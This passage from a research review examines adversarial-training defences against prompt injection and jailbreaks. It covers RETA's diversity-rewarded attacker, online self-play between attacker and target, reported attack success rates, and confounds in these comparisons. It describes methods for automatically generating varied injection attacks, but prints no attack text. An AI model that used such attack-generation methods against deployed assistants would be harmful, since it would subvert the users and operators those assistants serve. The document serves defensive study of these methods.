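He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that prompt injection defences fail because the attacks used to train them come from a few templates. In a pilot, RL-Hammer, the trained attacker described earlier, generated attacks against Qwen3-4B that clustered on two templates. The team then trained Qwen3-4B on these attacks together with a standard set of fixed attacks. Afterwards, the success rate of attacks from a family not included in the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

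The paper reports both the clustering and the rise, but it compares the model before any of this training with the model after all of it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clustered attacks. Attack success still fell overall, from 33.3% to 19.6% on average across five held-out attack families, and from 57.5% to 40.0% for an adaptive attack that searches for new wordings.

Even that average is hard to interpret, because the generated attacks clustered on two templates that have the same names as two of the five held-out families. The training had probably covered those two families by accident, which could explain how average attack success fell while success on one of the others rose. If so, the pilot shows that the model became resistant to little beyond the attacks it was trained on, which supports the team's argument better than the average does.

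#### How the dictionary works

Their defence, RETA, trains a new attacker whose reward includes a term for variety. A language model reads each injection and writes a short record of its strategy, and an encoder turns the record's explanation into an embedding. The system then learns a dictionary of 32 basic strategies, also stored as embeddings, that can rebuild all the records it has collected:

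record ≈ weight₁ × strategy₁ + weight₂ × strategy₂ + … + weight₃₂ × strategy₃₂

The learning procedure minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, so each record uses only a few of the 32 basic strategies. Near-duplicate records share the same strategies, while an attack that combines two methods can draw on both.

For a new injection, the system finds the five basic strategies with the largest weights. A judge model reads their descriptions and scores from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the injection. The reward is

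diversity reward = 1 − (score − 1) ÷ 4

Suppose the dictionary already includes asking about past promotions. An attack on the umbrella shop that asks about last summer's sale might score 5 and earn 0. The first attack that uses a crossword clue might score 2 and earn 0.75. Every 50 training steps, the system adds the successful attacks that scored 1 or 2 to its collection and relearns the dictionary, so later crossword clues earn less.

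Adding a question about owls shouldn't increase the diversity reward much, because the record describes the strategy, not the whole text. But this depends on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model writing good records. RETA also lacks CoFiBreak's effectiveness threshold, so a strange injection that fails can still earn the diversity reward. RETA limits this by giving attack success a larger weight.

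#### With and without the reward

He et al. ran the attacker with and without the diversity reward and divided each run into five phases of 50 steps. They trained a fresh copy of the target on the attacks from each phase and tested it on ChatInject, an attack family left out of training.

| | Explained by a fixed dictionary, first → last phase | Success of the unseen attack, first → last phase |
|---|---|---|
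| Without the reward | 0.797 → 0.860 | 20% → 25% |
| With the reward | 0.777 → 0.659 | 50% → 20% |

The trends match the team's prediction, but the run with the reward ended at the success rate where the other run began, and the final gap between the runs was five points. All four success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a small test set. If it had 40 cases, that gap would be two cases. The explanation scores are partly circular because the team built the fixed dictionary from the earlier pilot's attacks, and the run without the reward used the pilot's attacker.

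The complete defence did much better, reducing the average success rate of six adaptive attacks against Qwen3-4B from 32.1% to 2.9%. The best competing defence, MetaSecAlign, allowed 12.5%. He and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on others, with attackers that hadn't written the training data, so they avoided the problem of using the same generator for training and testing.

However, much of the gain may come from reasoning rather than variety, because RETA also trains the target to consider, before each action, whether the action serves the user's task. When the team added this reasoning to the pilot's training, average attack success on the held-out families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. A later table gives the same attack success and user-task completion figures, 4.19% and 51.2%, for a version described as "red-teaming only", so one of the entries may be a mistake. None of the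 component tests removes only the diversity reward, so they don't isolate its effect.

*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025) reports that training a model to reason from safety guidelines makes it more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

### When the attacks adapt to the target

A training set can also change as the target learns. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both attacker and target, so that it rewrites requests as attacks and then answers them. The attacker also earns a reward when the target refuses a harmless request, which discourages the target from refusing everything.

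Self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed target. GPT-4o sorted the attacks by tactic, and 86.3% of those from the fixed-target attacker used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the fixed-target attacker.

The resulting models were more robust to X-Teaming, which wasn't used in their training. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on a 7-billion-parameter one, and from 76% to 66% on a 14-billion-parameter one. These models had trained only on single messages, so some protection carried over to conversations. The team didn't run X-Teaming against a model trained on fixed attacks, so the result doesn't show that self-play was needed.

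One ablation suggests that variety wasn't the main cause of the robustness. In the standard version, each side reasons privately before writing its message. Without this reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of any version the team measured. The table gives attack success rates against the 14-billion-parameter model on four sets of disguised harmful requests.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
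|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% |

Each version of self-play did better than the other on two of the four benchmarks, and both beat fixed attacks on all four. Adapting the attacks as the target changes seems to have mattered more than varying them. Lower variety may have made the model refuse more harmless requests. A Llama model trained without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 93.6% for the full method. But removing the reasoning changed how the model answered as well as how it attacked, so it isn't clear which change made the model refuse so often.

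### What these comparisons leave confounded

None of these experiments changes only the variety of the attacks. The table lists what else differed.

| Comparison | Same amount of data? | Same source of attacks? | Tested with attacks from elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData and XGuard-Train | Probably not | No, two different attackers | No, only with the two attackers that wrote the sets |
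| One rewriting method and six | Yes | Same requests, but the mix was filtered for success | On some tests |
| RETA's attacker without and with the diversity reward | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed attacks and self-play | No, self-play used about 50% more samples | No | Mostly |

A cleaner experiment would draw two training sets from one large pool of successful attacks by a single attacker. For the umbrella shop, a team could use 2,000 conversations that all ask about past promotions and another 2,000 spread evenly over twenty methods. The attacks in both sets would need to succeed equally often against the untrained assistant, and the conversations would need to end in refusals written the same way. The team would train one copy of the assistant on each set, then have a different attacker test both copies with methods found in neither set. It would also count how many ordinary customers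 each copy turns away, because an assistant that refuses everyone would look robust.

The same pool could be used to test the diversity scores. The team would draw perhaps ten sets of 2,000 conversations with different Vendi scores, mean distances and technique counts, train a copy on each, and check which score best predicts success on the unseen methods. A score that doesn't predict this success would be a poor basis for choosing training attacks.
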